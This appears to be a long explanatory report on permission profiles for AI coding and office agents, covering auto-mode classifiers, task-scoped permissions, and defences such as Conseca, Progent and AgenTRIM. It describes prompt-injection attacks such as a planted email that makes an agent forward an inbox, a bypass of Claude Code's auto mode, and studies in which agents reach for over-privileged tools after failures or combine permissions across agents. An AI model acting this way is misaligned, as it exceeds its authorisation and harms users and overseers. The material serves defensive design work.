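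A boundary such as a firewall works the same way every time, while a classifier can misjudge an action. In March, Willison was unconvinced by auto mode's protection against prompt injection because AI-based defences are "non-deterministic by nature", and he wanted coding agents to run in a sandbox by default. When Anthropic published its August results, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results.

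Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode is a security boundary. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that, after a researcher found a way past auto mode, Anthropic called it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. Anthropic said the real boundary was operating-system isolation combined with control of network egress. Its documentation also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and the August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar warning about OpenAI's reviewer.

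In the cost model, asking before the agent deletes a production table costs about 12, even with a reviewer that catches 89% of misuses, while denying costs 0.6. A better reviewer is a good reason to replace an ask rule whose prompts people no longer read, but not to remove a deny rule that protects something irreplaceable.

Users can make a similar mistake by relying on instructions they give in conversation. If a user types "don't push", the classifier will block attempts to publish code, even where its default rules would allow them. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation at each check, and the instruction may disappear when the software shortens a long session. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

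### When nobody is there to answer

Many agents run overnight or as part of an automated build, when nobody is available to approve actions. If the harness waited for an answer, one prompt could hold up the job until morning, so most of the systems described here refuse any action that needs approval. In Claude Code, an automated run starts in Manual mode if no other mode is chosen, and any call that needs approval fails unless a rule or another program has approved it. The `dontAsk` mode refuses even actions the user has marked "ask".

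When an agent in Claude Code's auto mode tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, Claude Code blocks the deletion and the agent carries on with other work. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code blocks such deletions without showing a prompt.

Turning "ask" into "deny" when no reviewer is available follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but it doesn't always give the smallest expected loss. In the restart example, denying is right without a reviewer because its expected loss is 24, compared with 40 for allowing. If the possible loss were 10,000 instead of 20,000, asking would still be best during the day, but at night allowing would be better, with an expected loss of 20 compared with 24 for denying. The harness can't make this calculation, so the profile's author has to do it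 in advance.

Before an agent runs unattended, its owner should therefore go through the ask rules. Some can become narrow allow rules, such as permission to restart a particular test server. An automated reviewer can handle others, though OpenAI's reviewer has no requests to review under Codex's `never` setting. For the rest, the agent can record the request for someone to consider in the morning and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

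### Actions that can be undone

A mistake costs less if somebody can reverse it. Suppose an undo works with probability *u* and costs *c*. The expected loss from a misuse is then:

*L*′ = *u*·*c* + (1 − *u*)·*L*

If a tested backup of the production table works 99% of the time and costs 200 to restore, the loss falls from 100,000 to about 1,200, and the expected cost of allowing the deletion falls from 100 to 1.2. Denying is still cheapest at 0.6, because the agent rarely needs to delete the table. But for a clean-up job that needs the deletion 10% of the time, denying would cost 3, and asking a careful reviewer would become the best option at about 1.1. Without the backup, asking would cost 11.

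The same reasoning applies to auto mode. The agent can edit files in the project without consulting the classifier because version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code, lets people review the edits later. Work that hasn't been saved to version control lacks this protection, so before a command that could discard it, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the classifier.

People can easily overestimate how reversible an action is. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the volume that its agent deleted. Undoing a mistake also depends on somebody noticing it in time. If an agent corrupts a few customer records and the company keeps backups for 30 days, damage discovered on day 40 may be permanent.

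Some harmless-looking actions can't be undone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system, but nobody can reliably undo a disclosure. It recommends looking at an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious result the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. An agent that can only draft an email to a customer can at worst produce a bad draft. If it can also send the email, the worst result is a disclosure that the company can't take back.

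### Code review, code editing, refunds and database migration

The same reasoning leads to different defaults in four common jobs. The table is a starting point for a company that has a sandbox, working version control and somebody available to answer prompts:

| Work | Allow | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code | Read the code, run tests in a sandbox, comment on the change | Request a large or expensive test run | Approve or merge the change |
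| Editing code | Edit project files, run tests, open a draft proposal | Add a new outside software package | Turn off security tests, release to customers |
| Customer refunds | Read the order, make small refunds to the original payment method | Make larger or unusual refunds | Pay a new account |
| Database migration | Write the migration and test it on a copy | Run the reviewed migration on the live database through a separate step | Make any other change to the live database |

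**Code review** needs few prompts because the agent mostly reads and comments. The main risk is that a comment may trigger an action. On some projects, for example, writing `/deploy` in a comment starts a release. Auto mode blocks comments that act as such commands. It also stops the agent from approving its own proposed change or merging one that no human has approved. A review agent that could merge code would no longer provide the independent check it was meant to.

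A review agent can also cause fatigue by raising too many doubtful objections. When OpenAI deployed its own code reviewer, it accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a noisy system.

Agents doing **code editing** can be allowed to make more changes, because version control makes most of them reversible until the code reaches users. In OpenAI's guide, an agent fixing a bug in a private repository may inspect the code, run approved tests and open a draft proposal, but not merge it. If the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test, the repository's own rules should block both.

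Companies shouldn't assume that a product's defaults set the same limits. In March, auto mode's standard rules blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. According to the current documentation, the agent can push to any branch of the working repository, including the default one, subject to checks on the content and some exceptions. If code on the default branch goes straight to customers, the company should require human approval on the hosting service or add an ask rule.

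**Customer refunds** are harder to reverse, and misuse is likely to be more common than for most actions because the customer who writes the request also receives the money. If 2% of requests were improper, the expected loss on a £30 refund would be 60p, less than the £1 cost of a prompt. On a £2,000 refund it would be £40, so a careful review would be well worth paying for. But an agent tricked into making 100 refunds of £30 would lose £3,000 without triggering a prompt, so the profile also needs limits per customer and per day.

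A payment can be within its limits and still fall outside the agent's task. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be acceptable, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Likewise, permission to make refunds shouldn't let an agent promise compensation or change the terms of a customer's account. A prompt that asks a person to approve a larger refund should show the order, amount, recipient and reason, taken from the company's records rather than from the agent's summary.

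A **database migration** changes how a live database is organised, for example by adding or removing a column. Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents includes attempted migrations against a production database, and auto mode now blocks production migrations by default. A single rule for all migrations would treat adding an empty column, which is usually easy to reverse, the same as removing a full one, which destroys data unless somebody has kept a copy.

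A practitioner writing on mejba.me goes further and forbids agents to write directly to the production database in any mode, even if a classifier would allow it. All changes must be made through reviewed scripts. Each script runs as a transaction, so either all of its changes take effect or none do. Running a script twice has the same result as running it once. Making changes this way also leaves a record of them.

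This lets a person review one complete script instead of approving commands one by one. The reviewer can test the script on a copy and check that the backup works. Approval should apply to that exact script, so that the agent can't alter it afterwards, and a separate step should run it, as with a monitoring agent's repairs.

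## Is one general policy better than many narrow profiles?

Code review, refunds and database migrations need different defaults, but instead of writing a profile for each, a company could maintain one policy broad enough for everything its agents do.

A single policy is easy to review because an auditor can learn what the company's agents can do from one document. A correction reaches every agent at once, and nobody can pick the wrong profile. A single policy also avoids the gaps that separate profiles can leave, such as when a log watcher hands a fault to a repair agent whose profile omits the faulty server.

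One general policy has to permit everything that any of the jobs needs, so a log watcher, for example, would also have the network tester's intrusive tools. Narrow profiles limit the damage that a mistake or an attacker can do in any one task, but somebody has to write them, choose between them and keep them up to date.

### How much exposure narrowing removes

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured the benefit on 600 synthetic office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. The tasks drew on 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, and each task had a label listing only the permissions it needed.

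Noyan sorted the permissions into three tiers by risk and gave each tier a weight:

| Tier | Permissions | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 (lowest risk) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

An agent with all 15 permissions therefore has an exposure of 31. Removing one permission from Tier 1 and one from Tier 2 lowers it by 5, or about 16%.

Three layers of rules decide what an agent gets, and it receives a permission only if all of them allow it:

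- A **role ceiling** sets the most that any agent in a department may hold.
- A **task classifier** reads the task description before the agent starts and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission.
- A list of **forbidden combinations** removes one permission from certain dangerous pairs.

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa-large, a very small language model by current standards. Riskier permissions require a higher estimate from the classifier. At the recommended setting, the minimum estimate is 0.8 for Tier 1, 0.6 for Tier 2 and 0.4 for Tier 3. Reading a database is a Tier 1 permission, so an estimate of 0.7 isn't enough to grant it.

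Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100:

| Rules in force | Average exposure left | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|
| None, every task gets all 15 permissions | 31 | 0% |
| Role ceilings | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Task classifier | 4.89 | 84.2% |
| Role ceilings and task classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% |
| All three layers | 4.85 | 84.4% |

Role ceilings removed little exposure because each department does varied work, and a ceiling must cover everything the department might do. Engineering's ceiling still has an exposure of 26, and the lowest, for Legal and Compliance, has 16. Each ceiling is in effect a general policy for one department, so a company that wrote one profile per department could expect a similarly modest benefit.

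The baseline gives every agent all 15 permissions, which few companies would do, so it overstates the benefit of every layer. Many companies already have role ceilings, and adding the classifier to them removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

The measure also counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Adding role ceilings to the classifier slightly improved the score, but only because the ceilings removed a necessary permission from two tasks. Still, of the 4.89 points of exposure the classifier left on the average task, only 0.53 came from permissions the task didn't need.

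### The price in blocked work

At the recommended setting, 21 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Role ceilings raised the number to 23.

Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for enforcing the system in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of grants that were correct, averaged over the permissions. No setting met both conditions:

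| Thresholds for Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | Tasks missing a needed permission | Precision | Unneeded exposure per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.941 | 0.42 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 (recommended) | 21% | 0.915 | 0.53 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 21% | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 for all | 22% | 0.898 | 0.65 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 18% | 0.885 | 0.72 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 16% | 0.832 | 0.97 |

Noyan tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, as an alternative classifier. It withheld fewer needed permissions but granted more unneeded ones. At its loosest setting, 10% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, which just fails the standard, and precision fell to 0.697.

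If a company ran 1,000 similar tasks a day with both role ceilings and the recommended classifier, about 230 would stall or have to ask for more access. That many requests could easily bring back approval fatigue. One remedy is to give a stalled task its department's full ceiling. Assuming the stalled tasks are otherwise typical, average exposure would then be about 0.77 × 4.85 + 0.23 × 22.35 = 8.9, still 71% below the starting point. But somebody would have to check that each request was genuine, because an agent following injected instructions could also report a missing permission.

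Noyan blames most of the remaining errors on permissions that are too coarse. The permission to read a database accounted for 34% of the weighted over-grants, and it covers both harmless and highly sensitive tables. Splitting it by sensitivity would probably help. Coarse permissions explain the under-grants less well, because those were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. Replacing the classifier's judgement on external email with a fixed list of rules reduced the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 18%, but Noyan found no simple rule that would bring it under 10%.

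### Forbidden combinations

The third layer looks for pairs of permissions that would let an agent read sensitive material and send it out, much like the lethal trifecta. It has three rules:

| If the agent has | The system removes | Exempt departments |
|---|---|---|
| Database reading and web requests | Web requests | Data and Analytics |
| Database reading and external email | External email | Security, Customer Success, Finance, Data and Analytics |
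| Reading of uploaded files and web requests | Web requests | None |

When applied after the recommended classifier, these rules removed no further exposure, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair outside the exempt departments. The exemptions turned out to be necessary, because when Noyan dropped them, exposure fell by only another 0.6 percentage points, while the number of tasks missing a needed permission rose from 23 to 28.

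A backup layer may still be useful if the layer in front of it fails. Noyan therefore also applied the rules directly to the role ceilings, as if an attacker had bypassed the classifier:

| Department | Exposure before | Exposure after | Reduction | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31%) |
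| Security | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Customer Success | 21 | 21 | 0% | 0 of 120 |
| Finance | 19 | 19 | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Legal and Compliance | 16 | 16 | 0% | 0 of 60 |

This is a poor tradeoff, especially in Data and Analytics. The rules blocked so many tasks because they were based on the permissions an agent held, not the ones it was going to use. Every department's ceiling includes reading uploaded files, so the third rule removed web requests from analysts' agents that had no uploaded file to read. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks needed both permissions in the pair that blocked it.

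Noyan proposes checking combinations of permissions while the agent works. An agent could hold both permissions, but once it had used one, the harness would refuse the other. This should remove nearly all the unnecessary blocking, although Noyan has not tested it. The approach would also leave both credentials within the agent's reach, so a flaw in the harness could expose them.

### Limits of the data

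A language model wrote the tasks and, separately, the labels, using one invented company policy. Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, reports a human check of 60 of them, with close agreement once the reviewers had settled their differences. Noyan also revised the tasks and the policy together, which cut the number of tasks that exceeded their department's ceiling from 46 to 3. Roles in a real company are unlikely to fit the work so neatly.

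The 21% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 test tasks. By the usual statistical estimate, the true rate for tasks like these could be from about 14% to 30%, though even 14% would miss the standard. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the classifier might do worse on tasks from other departments.

Every task in the experiment was legitimate. Noyan expects that hostile text in a task description could make the classifier grant too much authority, but did not measure how often this would happen. No agent carried out the tasks, so the experiment measures only what an agent could misuse. Other evidence is needed to determine whether agents use authority they don't need.

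### What agents do with authority they don't need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios across eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario gave the agent one task and six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three of the tools had broader access, made bigger changes or bypassed a safeguard.

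In one scenario, the user asks the agent to record a new manager for an employee. The standard tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. One more powerful tool writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory.

The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error. The agent had five turns to retry, switch to another standard tool or use a more powerful one. The researchers counted the choice as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying every standard one.

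The rate exceeded 30% for six of the 11 models and reached 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, but it was under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made agents much less careful. GPT-5.2 went straight to a more powerful tool in 5 scenarios, but it turned to one in 13 scenarios after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two.

General safety training didn't reliably stop models from choosing more powerful tools than they needed. The researchers tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Both became far less likely to do harm, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training models to choose the less powerful tool worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

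In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They also counted agents that turned to a more powerful tool after trying all three standard ones. These choices were unnecessary too, because every standard tool worked on the second attempt. The results for the five larger models were:

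| Model | Used a more powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one | Finished without one, given labels and an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

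Claude's low completion rate reflects caution. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

The last column shows the results when every tool's description stated its privilege level and the prompt told the agent to prefer the lowest. The labels alone mostly made agents try the standard tools first and then use a powerful one anyway. The instruction, which also advised retrying at the same level, had a larger effect. Even with both, Qwen3.5-397B finished barely half of the scenarios without using a more powerful tool. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add to enforcement but can't replace it.

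Under a general policy that permits all six tools, the outcome depends on which model the company uses and whether anything goes wrong. A narrow profile that leaves out the three powerful tools gives the same protection with any model. But the scenarios make narrowing look easier than it is, because the researchers made sure the standard tools were sufficient. Someone writing a real profile has to work out which tools are sufficient, and a wrong guess could cause an under-grant. The planned errors also made the agents look worse than they would on an ordinary day. When every tool worked immediately, Qwen3-8B used a more powerful one in only 8.1% of scenarios. None of the tested models is among today's strongest, which may behave better.

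A separate test, *FORTIS* (2026), found similar behaviour without any attack on the agent. When a request covered several items, models often chose a tool with access to many resources, though they could have used a narrower one repeatedly. They also chose more powerful tools to get optional features that the narrower tools lacked.

### Why scope to the task?

Companies traditionally give people access by role because changing an employee's permissions for every task would take too long. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can choose the permissions in a fraction of a second. Noyan trained the classifier in about 14 minutes on a single graphics processor.

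Governments and developers in several countries now recommend tying an agent's permissions to its current task. They argue that nobody can safely delegate work to an agent without some assurance that it will stay within the scope of that work. Permissions fixed at deployment can't give this assurance, so permissions should change with the task, and any wider access should need explicit authorisation.

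The principle doesn't necessarily require a new profile for each task, though software can generate one. Choosing the closest of several existing profiles would also follow it. Noyan's results suggest that those profiles should describe kinds of work, such as explaining a failed build, because departments are too broad.

### What happens when profiles multiply

Companies have had this problem when giving permissions to people. In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to roles, such as "accountant", and assigns people to those roles. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) describes how this can lead to "role explosion", when a large organisation needs thousands of roles to cover slightly different sets of permissions.

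The number of narrow profiles grows quickly because each yes-or-no condition can double it. Suppose the right permissions for an agent depend on ten such conditions, including whether it works on a live system, whether it reads text from outsiders and whether a person is available to answer prompts. A company would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, profiles to cover every combination.

Few organisations can maintain many narrow profiles. The University of Edinburgh's *Review roles mechanism*, a plan to reorganise the roles on its computing system, describes roles that had become unmanageable, some obsolete and others unused. Outdated agent profiles could also give agents access they shouldn't have. For example, if a profile lists a server by its network address and the company later gives that address to a payroll machine, an agent using the old profile has access to payroll.

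Even profiles in regular use tend to grow. Slides from the security conference Black Hat, *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion* (2023), explain that when somebody needs a permission for a one-off job, an administrator may add it to the role, and everyone with that role then keeps it. Similarly, if a team adds permission to delete files to an agent's profile for one clean-up, every later agent with that profile can delete files too. With a single policy, the addition would affect more agents, but a reviewer would only have to check one place to find it.

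More profiles also mean more chances to choose the wrong one. People who are tired of refusals may pick the broadest, as many Claude Code users did when they started sessions in bypass mode. Automatic selection also makes mistakes. At one of Noyan's settings, 21% of tasks lost something they needed and 23% received something they didn't. A general policy avoids selection errors only by giving unneeded permissions to almost every task, so the risk of such errors is a weak argument for it. The difficulty of maintaining hundreds of profiles is a much stronger argument.

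Some organisations accept broader access to keep the number of roles down. Evolveum's *Role Explosion*, a guide for people who manage access to company systems, describes deliberately creating roles that grant much more than least privilege would allow, so that more people can share them. Employment contracts and professional judgement provide some protection when people hold the extra access, but there is much less protection when the holder is an agent that turns to a more powerful tool after one failed call.

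### Narrow agents that are powerful together

Splitting work among narrow agents may also protect less than their profiles suggest. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that agents can combine their permissions through shared files, approvals and messages. Suppose one agent can read customer records and write to a shared folder, and another can read that folder and send email. Neither profile allows an agent to email customer records to a stranger, but the two agents could do it together. An agent that approves access requests can also be powerful, even if it can't open any data itself.

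Parisel therefore proposes "least autonomy" as an addition to least privilege. A reviewer should consider what an agent can do itself and what it could do through the agents it can influence. To find the most important links, Parisel calculates a distance between any two actions on different resources:

*d* = *F* ÷ 2^(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the level of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, with 0 for the whole company and 1 for a department. *F* runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. The distance is greatest for sensitive resources in different departments.

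One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. For a shared file or ticket, the strength of the link is the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The company sets a threshold and maps every link at or above it. An agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach through those links.

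For example, the log watcher writes tickets in the IT department's system. A repair agent reads those tickets and the settings of a payroll server in Finance. The two resources have only the whole company in common, so *D* is 0. If *F* is 1.5, the strength of the link is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. If the threshold is 0.5, the link goes on the map, and a reviewer can ask whether a misleading log entry could lead to a change to the payroll server. If the repair agent could read only IT's resources, the strength would be 1.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.19, and the link would not appear.

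The example also reveals a weakness in the distance, which ignores what an action does. Restarting a server therefore counts the same as deleting its disk, and a dangerous link within one department could fall below the threshold. Parisel presents the map as a measure of what a set of permissions makes possible and offers no evidence of how often agents misuse such links.

This is a reason to review profiles together, but it doesn't favour a general policy. A single agent with all the permissions could email the customer records alone. Splitting the work at least lets the company add a check between the agents, such as the restricted form that a monitoring agent might use to request a repair.

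### A few profiles over one list of prohibitions

A company can combine the two approaches by writing a few profiles and one list of prohibitions that applies to all of them. Kuhn and colleagues proposed a similar approach for people. Conditions that rarely change, such as a person's position, determine the role, while separate rules cover conditions that change often, such as the time of day. These rules can only take permissions away. With ten yes-or-no conditions, of which four are stable and six are not, the company needs at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules, a total of 80 instead of 1,024.

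Because the rules never add permissions, a reviewer can read a role and know the most that anyone in it could do. This keeps much of the ease of review that makes a single policy attractive. The arrangement works only if no profile can override the shared list, so a product that lets the more specific profile take precedence, as Amazon Quick does, is a poor choice for absolute limits.

An agent's profile can often have blanks for the details that change. A company that tests a different part of its network each month needs one testing profile, and somebody fills in that month's targets and end date. Two agents that watch logs for different products can share a profile in the same way. Two kinds of work need separate profiles when a shared one would give either a dangerous permission it doesn't need. That clearly applies to testing a network and watching its logs, but probably not to explaining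 failed builds and summarising open issues, which both mostly involve reading the same repository.

The shared list has to be short. Two of Noyan's three prohibitions needed exemptions, and the one with no exemptions blocked nearly a third of the analysts' tasks when the classifier was absent. "Never run intrusive tools" would be a sensible rule for most agents but would make the network tester useless. Better candidates for the list are actions that no agent's job requires, such as changing its own permissions, erasing the record of its actions or deleting the company's only backups.

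Prohibited combinations can go on the list too, if the system checks them as the agent works. In the "elastic" scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose for agents whose needs change, the company's security staff prohibit certain combinations for all agents, and each agent's owner sets narrower limits. An agent that has read both private data and text from outsiders can't gain a way to send data out later in the same session. Any agents it starts have the same restriction. The scheme is still a proposal, and it can't follow data that the agent passes to an unrelated agent. Parisel's map might help to find that gap.

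Such a rule will sometimes stop legitimate work. A developer may want an agent to move part of a private project into a public repository, which requires reading private code and publishing some of it. Starting a new session doesn't help, because the agent would have to read the private code again. Parkinson and colleagues suggest either an exception that the owner approves for that one use, or a trusted step that removes anything sensitive and passes the result to a separate session. Either is safer than adding a permanent exemption to the profile, because the exemption would apply to every later task.

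## Who writes the profile, and can it change during a task?

A company can get a profile in three ways. An administrator can write it, software can build it from a record of what an agent did, or a model can generate it from the task. Each method has its own typical errors, and different people are in a position to tamper with the result:

| Origin | Likely errors | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
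| An administrator | Misses cases that nobody foresaw and goes out of date | Anyone who can edit the settings, including an agent that can write to them |
| Recorded use | Omits rare but necessary actions and includes mistakes from the recording | Anyone who can influence the agent during the recording |
| A model | Misjudges what the task needs | Anyone who can get text in front of the model that writes the rules |

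### Rules that administrators write

People write most of the profiles in commercial products, but many teams don't write detailed ones. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agent products, 9 of 35 participants controlled which data and tools their agents could use. Some also gave their agents very specific tools, which narrows access without a complicated rule.

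A written profile stays the same from one run to the next, and a colleague can check it before it takes effect. But its author can't anticipate every situation, as Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) point out in *Contextual Agent Security*. Deleting emails is reasonable if the user wants to clear out junk, but not if they want a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule about deletion will be wrong for one of these requests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people easily make mistakes in detailed rules, even with software to check them.

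The main protection against tampering is to store profiles where agents have no write access and to require a second person to approve each change, as many companies do for code.

### Profiles from recorded use

Linux administrators have long been able to build profiles from recordings of what a program does. AppArmor and SELinux are security systems that restrict what each program may do. In AppArmor's "complain" mode, a program runs normally while AppArmor logs the actions that its profile doesn't cover. A companion tool then suggests rules from the log, which the administrator can accept or reject. SELinux has a similar "permissive" mode and a tool called `audit2allow` that turns logged violations into rules.

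Building a profile from a recording works well for a program that does much the same thing every day, but an agent's next task may be quite different from the recorded ones. If a company records its log watcher during two quiet weeks, the agent may not need the backup server's logs in that time, and the resulting profile will then block access to them during the first serious outage.

A recording may also include actions the agent didn't need to take. Many of the agents that Yang and colleagues tested chose a powerful tool when a standard one would have been enough, and a profile learned from those runs would permanently permit the powerful tool. If the agent obeyed an injected instruction during the recording, the profile could permit that action too. Recording in a test environment with trusted inputs reduces this risk, but is less likely to capture the unusual cases that the profile should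 cover.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more cautious way to learn from use, which they call "plasticity". The agent gets some permissions only temporarily, and an audit counts how often it needs each one. If it needed a permission in, say, eight of its last ten tasks, the audit suggests making that permission permanent. The audit also suggests removing permanent permissions that the agent no longer uses. The owner decides, because frequent use is evidence that the work needs a permission but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time. The owner should also review the whole profile occasionally, since permissions that each look reasonable can together give the agent far too much access.

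Software can learn from the user's decisions as well as the agent's actions. Wu, Yang and colleagues, for example, use a few of a user's past choices to predict which data that user would share. Michael and Roesner found two other systems that update their rules whenever the user allows or refuses something. Neither system lets the user prevent or reverse the update, so one careless approval could affect many later tasks.

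### Profiles that a model generates from the task

Noyan's classifier read the task description and chose permissions from a fixed list. A language model can also write rules about the details of each tool call.

**Conseca**, which two Google researchers introduced in January 2025, writes its rules once, before the agent starts. Its model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and any other information the developer has marked as trusted, such as the names of the user's folders. For each operation, the model writes whether the agent may use it, any limits on the details of its use, and a short explanation. Ordinary code then checks every action against these rules, so a persuasive email can't change the result of that check.

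In one example, the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. Conseca's rules let the agent send email only from the user's account, only to company addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They forbid deleting anything. According to the explanation for the sending rule, the recipient must be on a list of work contacts, but the rule itself accepts any address at the company's domain. A user who approved the rules after reading only the explanation would think they were stricter than they are. Conseca relies on experts to catch such mismatches.

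Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 office tasks, five times each. The agent completed 12 tasks on average with Conseca and 14 with no rules. A fixed policy that blocked every change completed none, because every task required some writing. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever its urgent emails requested. These results are preliminary because they come from one planted email and an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

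Conseca's rules don't change during a task, so it can't adapt if the agent turns out to need another tool halfway through. It also checks actions one at a time, so a rule that allows one email, which may be harmless, could also let the agent send a thousand.

**Progent** (Shi, He and colleagues, April 2025) can change its rules as the agent works. The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. Alice's list includes posting a summary of recent mail on the messaging service Slack, so a model proposes new rules that also permit reading mail and posting messages. When the agent finds the right Slack account, the model narrows the rule to that recipient.

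One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the instruction fools the model, the model will propose a rule that permits sending email. Progent therefore has a conventional program compare each proposal with the current rules. It tests this condition:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Here *P* is the current policy, *P*′ is the proposed one, and *A* is the set of tool calls that a policy permits. The condition holds if the new policy permits nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent then applies the new policy automatically. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or under settings that the user chose beforehand. Hostile text can still make the model tighten the rules and block legitimate work, but it can't loosen them without approval.

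Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injected instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Without Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Nearly all the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything. The 1.0% result is pessimistic because it represents a user who approves everything. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a person reviewing them would be less likely to develop approval fatigue than one who reviews every action.

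On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The researchers knew which tools to trust, and the rules they wrote by hand stopped every attack. A model may be better at adapting rules to a task, but an administrator may know things about the tools that the model can't infer from their descriptions.

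Progent lets a company combine rules written by a model with fixed rules that administrators write for every task. The model's rules can't allow anything the administrators' rules forbid. But neither set of rules stops an attacker from influencing a choice that the task permits, such as which of several products to recommend.

### Filtering tools at each step

**AgenTRIM** (Betser, Bose and colleagues, January 2026) chooses which tools the agent can use at each step. Before deployment, it reads the agent's code and runs test prompts to find out what tools the agent has and what they do. In a test on 500 agent configurations, it found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. A company could use such an inventory however it writes its profiles, because nobody can write good rules for tools they don't know the agent has.

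AgenTRIM then labels each tool as low or high risk. By default, tools that only read are low risk and tools that change something are high risk. While the agent works, AgenTRIM handles its requests as follows:

- If the agent asks only for low-risk tools, it can use any low-risk tool.
- If it asks only for high-risk tools, it gets just the ones it requested, and a second model judges each call.
- If it asks for both, it gets the low-risk tools and has to request the others again at a later step.

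Betser and colleagues report that few attacks on AgentTRIM succeeded in the AgentDojo benchmark, and that it completed more tasks than several leading defences, including Progent. But they took the other systems' results from those systems' papers, so differences in setup may account for some of the gap. AgentTRIM took about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected agent and cost about twice as much.

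AgenTRIM's default labels would suit a monitoring agent poorly because a tool that reads customer records counts as low risk, so it would remain available throughout an investigation that needed only server metrics. Betser and colleagues let companies change the labels, and anyone using AgenTRIM with private data should do so.

### Checking the exact values

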